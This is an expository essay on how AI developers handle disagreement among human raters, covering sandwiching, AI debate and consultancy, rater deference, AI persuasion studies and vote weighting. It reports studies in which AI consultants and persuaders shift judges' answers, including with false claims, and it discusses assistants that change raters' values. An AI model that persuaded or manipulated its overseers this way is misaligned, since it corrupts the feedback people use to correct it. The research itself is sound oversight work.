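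The design assumes that the experts are right and that the non-experts want the same things, so it counts any remaining difference between the two groups as a competence gap. Suppose the nurse is the expert, half of the non-experts are like the lay rater, and half are like the third rater. Without help, the non-experts all choose A, so none of them matches the nurse. If an assistant told them all about the wrong dose, the half who are like the lay rater would switch to B and match the nurse. A researcher would conclude that the assistant had closed only half of the skill gap, when it had closed all of it.

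An assistant that changed people's values would get a better result. If it persuaded the third rater to weight accuracy at 0.6 and reassurance at 0.4, instead of the reverse, the rater's score for A would fall from +0.2 to −0.2. The rater would switch to B, and the researcher would count the switch as a corrected mistake.

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, with answer keys taking the place of live experts, so differences in values mattered little. One set came from specialised exams. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could question a chatbot as they liked.

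| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had outscored the model without help (84% or 89%), because sandwiching requires people who perform worse than the model on their own.

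People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they may not have been good at judging its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

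A rough calculation supports this. With four options per question, people who scored 57.2% alone would have known about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had copied the model's direct answers instead of guessing, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%, almost exactly what they achieved. This assumes the model is as accurate on the questions people don't know as on the ones they do. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. People probably contributed more there, since they could ask the model for quotations and check them against the text.

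### Debate and consultancy

A rater who relies on a single assistant may not notice when it is wrong. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's mistakes, making a false answer harder to defend than a true one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer. In most experiments they assign that answer at random, so the consultant is right half the time.

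Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants, but 78% with AI debaters and 80% with AI consultants. Recchia and colleagues describe two experiments from 2024. In one, by Khan and colleagues, judges sided more often with more capable consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, weak AI judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than with a consultant that could choose its own side.

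*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate works for people who already have strong beliefs. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Each judge gave an answer, spent three rounds with two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

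| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Before any assistance, the mainstream judges were right 63.8% of the time across all sessions and the sceptics 60.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer who excluded the sceptics as unreliable would have lost half of the judges and raised average accuracy by less than two points. The two groups had similar skill at this task despite their different outlooks, perhaps because general views on masks or vaccines don't help a judge decide whether a narrow claim is correct. But those views are largely beliefs about facts, so the study doesn't show how debate affects people with different priorities.

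Consultancy changed many answers without making them more accurate overall. Judges agreed with the consultant's position in 50% of sessions before hearing its argument and in 73% afterwards. Since the consultant was wrong about half the time, it caused about as many mistakes as it corrected. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% kept that answer.

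Debate also left a lot of factual disagreement. If every claim were equally hard and judges made mistakes independently, two judges who were each 63.2% accurate would agree on 0.632² + 0.368² ≈ 53% of claims. At 70.1% accuracy, they would agree on 58% and still disagree on 42%. All of that disagreement would come from mistakes, since each claim has only one right answer. A developer who assumed that debate had closed the competence gap would wrongly attribute it to values.

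### Groups of human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on misconceptions about science and technology. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each of the 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement, then either saw arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 or discussed the question with others, and then chose again. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic.

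Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people. With so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate can correct a misconception than that it makes people reliable judges.

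Pooling several people's answers gave better results. A simple vote was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, while a vote weighted by each person's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these votes from answers they had already collected. When people discussed the question with one another after seeing the debate, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

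Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Among the people who had seen a debate, 61.3% answered correctly overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 27.6% were that confident.

### AI judges

A developer might prefer to replace the human judges with AI models, which are cheaper. Carro and colleagues tried eight models that were weaker than the debaters, and most improved little with debate. With no beliefs added to the prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini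 2.5 Pro 10, while others hardly changed.

Discussion among AI judges could also make a correct minority give in. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when the researchers mixed models and gave them different personas. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave in 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%.

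The evidence about uniform panels is inconclusive. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities could be due to chance. They also cannot tell whether the mixture of models or the personas helped. But when they required uniform panels of three to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on deciding whether an answer deserves a reward, the task that matters most for training. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a consultant, a model that defended its own answer without a critic.

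The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. It helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing.

In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the arguments without testing them. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Each combination met both conditions or neither, so the five can't show which condition matters more. The researchers measured only the labels and didn't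 train a model on them.

If people behave similarly, a critic that points out the wrong dose in answer A will help a lay rater most when the rater looks up the maximum dose. A rater who accepts the critic's claims without checking them will also accept the wrong ones.

### When raters defer to the assistant

Outside these experiments, raters often know the AI's answer and expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested this situation by telling people that the AI was usually but not always correct. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to a chatbot, but they would have done better by copying the chatbot's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time.

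Half of the participants had also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. Opposing arguments may therefore help raters most when the assistant is wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. Their accuracy was 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Ten other people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 assisted participants.

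After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, a rater who confirms that a medicine treats the patient's condition may become more confident in the whole answer without checking the dose.

Deference can also make raters look more skilled than they are. If they all accepted every answer from an assistant that was right 75% of the time, they would agree on every question but be wrong on a quarter of them. Dawid and Skene's method would then give a low reliability score to a nurse who corrected the assistant, as it would to anyone who corrected mistakes that most raters share.

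### When assistance becomes persuasion

AI can also change people's minds on questions that have no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

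The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

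Agreement with a policy depends on both facts and values, and the researchers didn't measure which had changed. Their fourth experiment comes closer to testing values alone. People could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. People may still have given more because they learned what a donation could achieve.

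The same problem arises when an AI assistant tells a rater which of two medical answers is better. The lay rater might switch to B because they learned about the dose, while the third rater might switch because the assistant persuaded them to care less about reassurance. An answer key could confirm that the first change was an improvement, but not the second.

These results don't transfer directly to debate, because Hackenburg and colleagues' AI argued for one side without an opponent. If two debaters are equally persuasive, their effects might cancel out. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words per turn to keep judges' attention, and such a limit may also reduce the pressure on raters to accept claims they can't check.

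Much of the persuasion also wore off. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a developer collects labels straight after the conversation, when the effect is strongest. Collecting them later wouldn't reliably separate persuasion from learning, because people also forget facts.

Researchers could test whether the assistant changes raters' values by adding pairs of answers that contain no factual mistakes and differ only in how they balance detail and reassurance. Raters would judge these pairs before and after an AI helped them with the dosage question, and a control group would judge them twice without help. If both groups saw the same qualities in the answers but the assisted raters changed their choices more than the control group did, the assistant had probably changed their priorities.

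## When should experts outweigh the majority?

When an expert and several lay raters choose different answers, a developer who needs one label must decide how much weight to give each choice. If the question has a right answer, the best weights depend on how accurate each person is and how often people make the same mistakes. Accuracy may be irrelevant when the question is about values. Comparisons of chatbot answers usually involve both kinds of question, so a developer may have good reason to defer to an expert on one part of a comparison and not on another.

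### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. His jury theorem is about a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the voters to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth.

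Suppose lay raters judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. A majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, a majority of 39 is right 89.8% of the time, and a majority of 41 is right 90.3% of the time. It therefore takes about 40 lay raters to match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

### How much should each vote count?

Giving everyone an equal vote can waste an expert's knowledge. If the expert votes with four of these lay raters, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone.

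Nitzan and Paroush derived the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). A voter who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total weight wins. The formula follows from Bayes's rule. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of their answer by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the expert a weight of 2.20 and each lay rater a weight of 0.41.

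If five lay raters all disagree with the expert, their total weight is 2.03, which is less than the expert's, and the expert's answer has a 54% chance of being right. A sixth lay rater brings the total to 2.43, and the chance falls to 44%. In a larger group only the margin matters, so the expert should still decide the label when 41 lay raters split 23 to 18 against the expert, a margin of five. Combining the expert's vote with those of 41 lay raters in this way gives the right label about 95% of the time, compared with about 90% for either alone.

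The weights are the best possible only if voters make independent mistakes, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the developer knows how accurate each voter is (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*). Unequal starting odds are easy to adjust for. If only one answer in ten contains a dosage error, the developer adds a weight of 2.20 to the "no error" side, as much as one expert's vote.

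Unknown accuracy is a bigger problem. The formula would give infinite weight to an expert who has answered three out of three test questions correctly. Berend and Kontorovich discuss a safer rule for short records, which sets each rater's weight to their observed accuracy minus one half. A 90% record then counts four times as much as a 60% record, instead of more than five times as much, so the rule underweights an outstanding expert. They also give a Bayesian solution, in which three correct answers out of three imply an 80% chance of answering the next question correctly if every level of accuracy is equally plausible at the start. The resulting weight of 1.39 is enough to outweigh three of the lay raters but not four.

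### When lay raters make the same mistake

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have read the same websites, learned the same rule of thumb or seen the same misleading sentence. *Jury Theorems* calls these shared influences "common causes", and they usually make errors cluster.

Suppose lay raters are each right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the other fifth, which contain something misleading. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but a bigger crowd helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. The table compares how often the majority is right in this case, with independent mistakes, and on a single question where a common misconception puts accuracy at 40%.

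| Lay raters | Independent mistakes | One question in five is misleading | Common misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 2% |

When some questions are misleading, no number of lay raters can match the expert, because the majority will be right on the ordinary questions but wrong on almost all the misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more general version of this result, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. That comparison assumes that people are more often competent than not across the range of questions. On the single question in the last column, each extra pair of lay raters makes the majority less likely to be right.

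A large majority can even be a sign that a question is misleading. Suppose 33 of 41 lay raters choose A. If their mistakes were independent, the odds in favour of A would be about 25,000 to 1. If one question in five is misleading, the odds are only 1.25 to 1, because misleading questions tend to produce larger majorities than ordinary ones. A nurse who chose B, and who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, would then have an 88% chance of being right.

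The formula gives a negative weight to anyone whose accuracy is below one half, which reverses their vote, as a negative reliability parameter does. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that mathematically optimal weights can cause problems in practice. Reversing votes also helps little on a single question, because a developer who knows that most people get it wrong already knows the answer.

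### Finding expertise without an answer key

A developer can estimate accuracy from test questions, or from agreement if most raters are competent. Neither works for a new question on which most people may be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect. Their "surprisingly popular" method has three steps:

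1. Each person answers the question.
2. Each person predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The researcher averages the predictions and picks the answer whose actual share of the votes is higher than predicted.

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters whether the dose in answer A is safe. Seventy say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 30 know the dose is too high, but they also know that few people know this, so they expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5%. Only 70% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

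The method works when people who know an uncommon fact also know what everyone else believes. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a superficial clue that reaches 80% of people if a statement is true and 70% if it is false. Most people see the clue in both cases and say "true", but a 70% vote for "true" is evidence that the statement is false, because a true statement would have received 80%. People's predictions of how others will answer help to show what vote to expect.

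Asking people how confident they are is not enough. Prelec and colleagues proved this with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model everyone reasons perfectly from what they know, and the two questions still produce identical votes and identical confidence:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
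|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. Weighting votes by confidence can still help on average, as it did after the AI debates about scientific misconceptions.

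The researchers tested the method on 490 questions with two possible answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The improvement over majority voting was largest for state capitals (48%) and much smaller for general knowledge (14%). In the general knowledge study, people predicted a fairly even split on most questions, so the method could rarely overturn the majority.

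The art prices show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional took into account that expensive works are rare, so the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

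McCoy and Prelec's version also estimates each person's expertise from their answers and predictions on many questions, without an answer key. But no version can recover knowledge that nobody in the group has, such as the maximum dose if none of the 100 raters knows it. A rater could also cheat by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win, though Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring scheme that rewards honesty.

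The method also produces an answer when no answer is correct. McCoy and Prelec cite a study that asked students whether they would wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. About half said they would, and they expected 61% of other students to do the same. Those who refused expected 30%. The average prediction was therefore about 46%, lower than the share who agreed, which makes wearing the sign the surprisingly popular choice but not the correct one. Similarly, if the more reassuring answer received more votes than raters predicted, that would not show that patients ought to prefer it.

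### Choosing the right rater for each question

A single weight for each rater works badly when skill depends on the subject, as in a mixed pool of nurses and programmers. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let the reliability parameter β depend on both the rater and the pair being compared. They trained AI systems to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk, using feedback from four simulated raters who each specialised in different situations.

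On the walking task, the trained system scored an average of 259 when a random rater judged each pair and 890 when the most reliable rater for that pair did. The balancing scores rose from 396 to 756, but they varied so much across the five runs that this difference could be due to chance. Some pairs fell outside every rater's speciality, as might happen when comparing a medical answer with a piece of code. Avoiding such pairs by comparing only similar behaviour raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because the system learned little from very similar pairs.

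These results show how much a developer could gain by knowing which raters are good at which subjects. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the program this information, which they acknowledge would not be possible with real people. A developer would have to estimate each rater's skill, for example by giving every rater test questions on every subject.

In a later paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the program chooses the most informative rater for each comparison. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, added the cost of asking and let the program decide when to ask. In simulations of a system that recommends research papers, their program learned more accurate scores when it could choose the rater than when it got one at random.

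A rater who makes some mistakes can be more informative than one who makes none. A perfect rater chooses the better answer every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. A rater with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time when the score gap is 1 and 88% of the time when the gap is 2, so the size of the gap can be estimated from how often the rater makes mistakes. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the system has to know whether one type of paper is three points more relevant than another or only one point. But the noisy professor in the example is too close to random to be useful for this. With a β of 0.01, the professor would prefer the more relevant type 50.75% of the time if the gap were three points and 50.25% if it were one, and it would take about 40,000 answers to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

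Nitzan and Paroush described voters with "identical objectives" but different abilities, and Freedman and colleagues likewise assume that all raters share the same values. Neither approach deals with raters whose values differ.

### Is anyone an expert on values?

To calculate a weight for someone's view on reassurance, a developer needs to know how often that person is right, but there may be no right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's own views to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the wider population. Raters' evidence counts because of what they know, while their authority comes from representing other people. The nurse can provide excellent evidence about doses, but a nursing qualification gives no authority to decide how much comfort patients should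 want.

The main argument for equal weight is that people affected by a decision are entitled to a say in it. *Jury Theorems* describes a version by the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people may be better judges of political questions than others. He still rejects rule by experts because nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by others.

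The weights also depend on how uncertain we are about who is competent. Suppose a developer thinks an ethics adviser is equally likely to be right 70% of the time or 30% of the time. The adviser then has a 50% chance of being right about the next question, so their vote gets a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The adviser may be an expert, but the developer has no reason to give their vote any weight until there is some evidence of that.

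Giving every rater an equal vote is not enough to make the result fair. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority, and that a group gains it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its choices. A vote among whichever freelancers are available meets neither condition. Majority rule is also harder to accept for a minority that loses every vote than for people who win some and lose others.

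Those who believe in moral expertise can reply that some questions of value do have right answers. As *Jury Theorems* points out, a standard that a society has constructed would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote, so the answers needn't rest on moral facts independent of human beings. If there are right answers, some people are probably better at finding them, perhaps because they have thought about similar cases for years or notice when their own judgments conflict. Giving everyone the same weight would then produce more mistakes, as it does for questions about doses.

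Some of what looks like moral expertise is knowledge of facts, such as how often frightened patients stop taking their medicine. It is harder to prove that a nurse also knows better how to weigh fear against accuracy. There is no agreed answer key to test this against, and using agreement with other nurses as the test would assume that nurses judge better. Coyne also notes an argument from standpoint epistemology, the study of how people's social position affects what they know. The argument is that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm the people affected. On that view, patients may understand the harm of a blunt answer better than nurses do.

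Adding more experts may not help much, because they often share a profession's outlook. If ten nurses' priorities had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them would reduce random variation less than averaging those of two independent people. The average could still be far from what patients want, just as lay raters who share a misconception can all be wrong about a dose.

Experts also disagree with one another, as the three psychiatrists did about empathy and disclaimers. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine researchers and IT professionals who had scored business proposals on six qualities. A language model given no information about the experts matched one expert's scores exactly in 34% of cases and another's in 2%. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though the rest moved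 by just one point. The 37.5% figure could come from as few as eight scores, so it is weak evidence of how consistent experts are.

The model was also much worse at imitating experts on some qualities than on others. After the researchers adjusted it to individual experts, it matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness and 6% for whether there was a need for the product. The researchers suggest that the harder qualities depend on outside knowledge or value judgments. The results only partly support this, since the model matched 34% of scores for market size, which also seems to require outside knowledge. The study measured how well one model could imitate each expert, not how much the experts agreed with each other, so it is indirect evidence about values.

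Giving the model the experts' stated criteria didn't help either, and made it less accurate for seven of the nine. Like the psychiatrists, the experts explained their scores only after giving them. A developer therefore can't rely on an expert's own account to show how much of a score came from knowledge and how much from personal priorities.

### Deferring to the nurse about the dose

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by asking separate questions. Coyne recommends splitting rating tasks into dimensions and choosing suitable raters for each. In the dosage example, the nurse would decide whether A's dose is wrong, and a representative group of patients would decide how much accuracy and reassurance matter. A would win despite its error if the patients cared more about reassurance than accuracy; otherwise B would win.

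Patients would need to know what the error could do before choosing their weights. They should defer to the nurse or a pharmacist on the medical question of how likely the dose is to cause harm, but how much risk they would accept for a more reassuring answer depends on their values.

Sometimes the developer has only overall choices and must decide whether to use the nurse's or the lay majority's. Both should be compared with the choice that the people affected would make if they knew the facts. Let w* be those people's weights and b* the true merits of A over B. For a nurse who perceives the facts correctly, and lay raters who share the affected people's priorities, the errors are

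nurse's error = Σ (w_nurse − w*)·b*

lay majority's error = Σ w*·(b_lay − b*)

The nurse's error comes from different values and the lay majority's from missing facts. In the dosage example, the results depend on how much the people affected care about accuracy:

| Their weight on accuracy | Their score if informed | Nurse's score | Lay majority's score | Closer to the informed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
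| 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.3 | Nurse |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | Nurse |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | Lay majority |

In the last row, the lay majority chooses the answer that informed patients would choose, but only by luck, since it doesn't know about the error.

### Conditions for deference

The two errors suggest that a developer should accept an expert's overall choice only if much of the disagreement is about facts. If the two answers contain the same information and differ only in tone, the lay raters have no factual error to correct, and deferring to the nurse can only replace other people's priorities with the nurse's.

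There should also be proof that the expert is more skilled at the task. A qualification isn't enough, since two of the three retina specialists, working alone, found no more cases of moderate or worse disease than other ophthalmologists did. Test questions with known answers are better evidence. If the expert is right 90% of the time and lay raters 60%, a 20-question test would usually be just long enough to distinguish the expert from one lay rater. A shorter test could easily miss or exaggerate the difference.

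The argument for deferring to experts is stronger when lay raters make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, a developer could recruit 40 lay raters instead of an expert, although one nurse might still be cheaper. If they have all learned the same outdated dose, recruiting more will not help. Test questions can also show whether mistakes are shared, because a shared misconception would make most raters fail the same questions, while independent mistakes would be spread across them.

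Finally, the expert's values should be close to those of the people affected. A developer could check this by asking nurses and patients to choose the better answer in pairs that have no factual mistakes, as in the test for persuasion by an AI assistant. If the two groups usually choose the same answers, the nurse's overall choice is a reasonable substitute for an informed patient's. If they don't, the developer should use the nurse's judgment of the dose and let patients decide how much the reassurance matters.

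## What should a pipeline do with each kind of disagreement?

Repeated ratings average out noise, and rewording the question more clearly helps when raters interpreted it differently. For a competence gap, a developer can supply the missing fact, give more weight to skilled raters or send the question to a specialist. None of these steps removes a difference in values, so the pipeline should keep that disagreement in the data. Each remedy can do harm if the developer misjudges the cause.

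| Cause | Remedy | Cost of a common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat and average | Treated as values: the model learns a "minority view" made of slips |
| Interpretive difference | Rewrite the criterion | Treated as values: the model learns a blend of two questions |
| Competence gap | Inform, reweight or route | Treated as values: a personalised model repeats its user's mistake |
| Value disagreement | Keep the spread | Treated as error: the model learns to ignore the minority |

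### Correcting the labels

If a rater slips 10% of the time, the majority of three ratings by that rater is wrong only 2.8% of the time, as long as the slips are random.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the harm an unclear criterion can do. In one half of their dataset, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, so neither half was enough alone. Raters who interpret "better" in these two ways without saying so would create the same mixture, with no record of which question each had answered. A developer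 can avoid this by asking both questions and deciding openly how to combine the scores. The questions shouldn't tell raters which quality matters more.

The best remedy for a competence gap depends on what the raters don't know. If they don't know a drug's maximum dose, the developer can tell them in one sentence. Judging a drug interaction may take years of training, so a specialist is a better choice for that task. Reweighting raters by their scores on items with known answers is useful for old labels that nobody can collect again, but it can't help if every rater missed the error.

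### How a mistake becomes a preference

Personalisation is risky before this sorting. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a common design, in which all raters share a few reward functions V and each rater n has personal weights on them:

rₙ(response) = Σ wₙₖ·Vₖ(response)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the shared functions measure accuracy and reassurance correctly, then in the dosage example A scores 1 lower than B on accuracy and 1 higher on reassurance. The lay rater, who missed the error, scores A at +0.3 relative to B. To reproduce that score, the accuracy weight w must satisfy −w + (1 − w) = 0.3, which gives w = 0.35. The lay rater's real weight is 0.7, so the model misrepresents a missed error as caring less about accuracy. The fitted weight is also close to the third rater's weight of 0.4, so the model barely distinguishes the two raters.

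Real systems learn from choices rather than exact scores, but a rater who repeatedly chose answers with errors they hadn't noticed would pull the estimate the same way. The personalised chatbot would then give the lay rater comforting answers with wrong doses, which they would reject if they knew about the errors. Models that allow a separate right answer for each group, such as NUTMEG, can also preserve a mistake that a group shares.

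### Rewards that keep the spread

Once the remaining disagreement is mostly about values, a developer can replace each response's single score with a distribution. In the simplest version, raters' scores for a response follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A 60/40 split means that the fraction inside the brackets is 0.253. The gap between the means could be 0.253 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.53 with a spread of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that choices alone can't fix this scale, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction.

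Their solution is to ask whether each response clears two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that match the shares of "yes" answers, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". If 84% of raters call a response at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so both μ and σ are 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, μ is still 0.5 but σ is about 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but raters' judgments of the second are about four times as spread out.

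Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They took most threshold labels from other reward models or language-model judges, with one overall score per response. Such labels can't show how much people disagree about a response, so a developer who wants to measure this disagreement should ask several raters both threshold questions.

You can't tell what caused a wide spread from its size either. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The extra spread in the combined data came from mixing two questions. It was still useful as a warning. When the researchers ranked responses by a very low point in each response's score distribution instead of its mean,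 one model's preference for jailbroken answers fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

A developer can also keep several complete reward functions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, choose functions rⱼ with weights αⱼ so that, for each pair,

Σ αⱼ·[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)] ≈ share of raters who prefer A

The bracket is 1 if function j prefers A and 0 otherwise. If raters split 60/40 in favor of A, the functions that prefer A would have a total weight of 0.6. The method needs no rater identities, and the number of functions depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of raters. As with any method that pools choices, the functions may not correspond to real groups of people.

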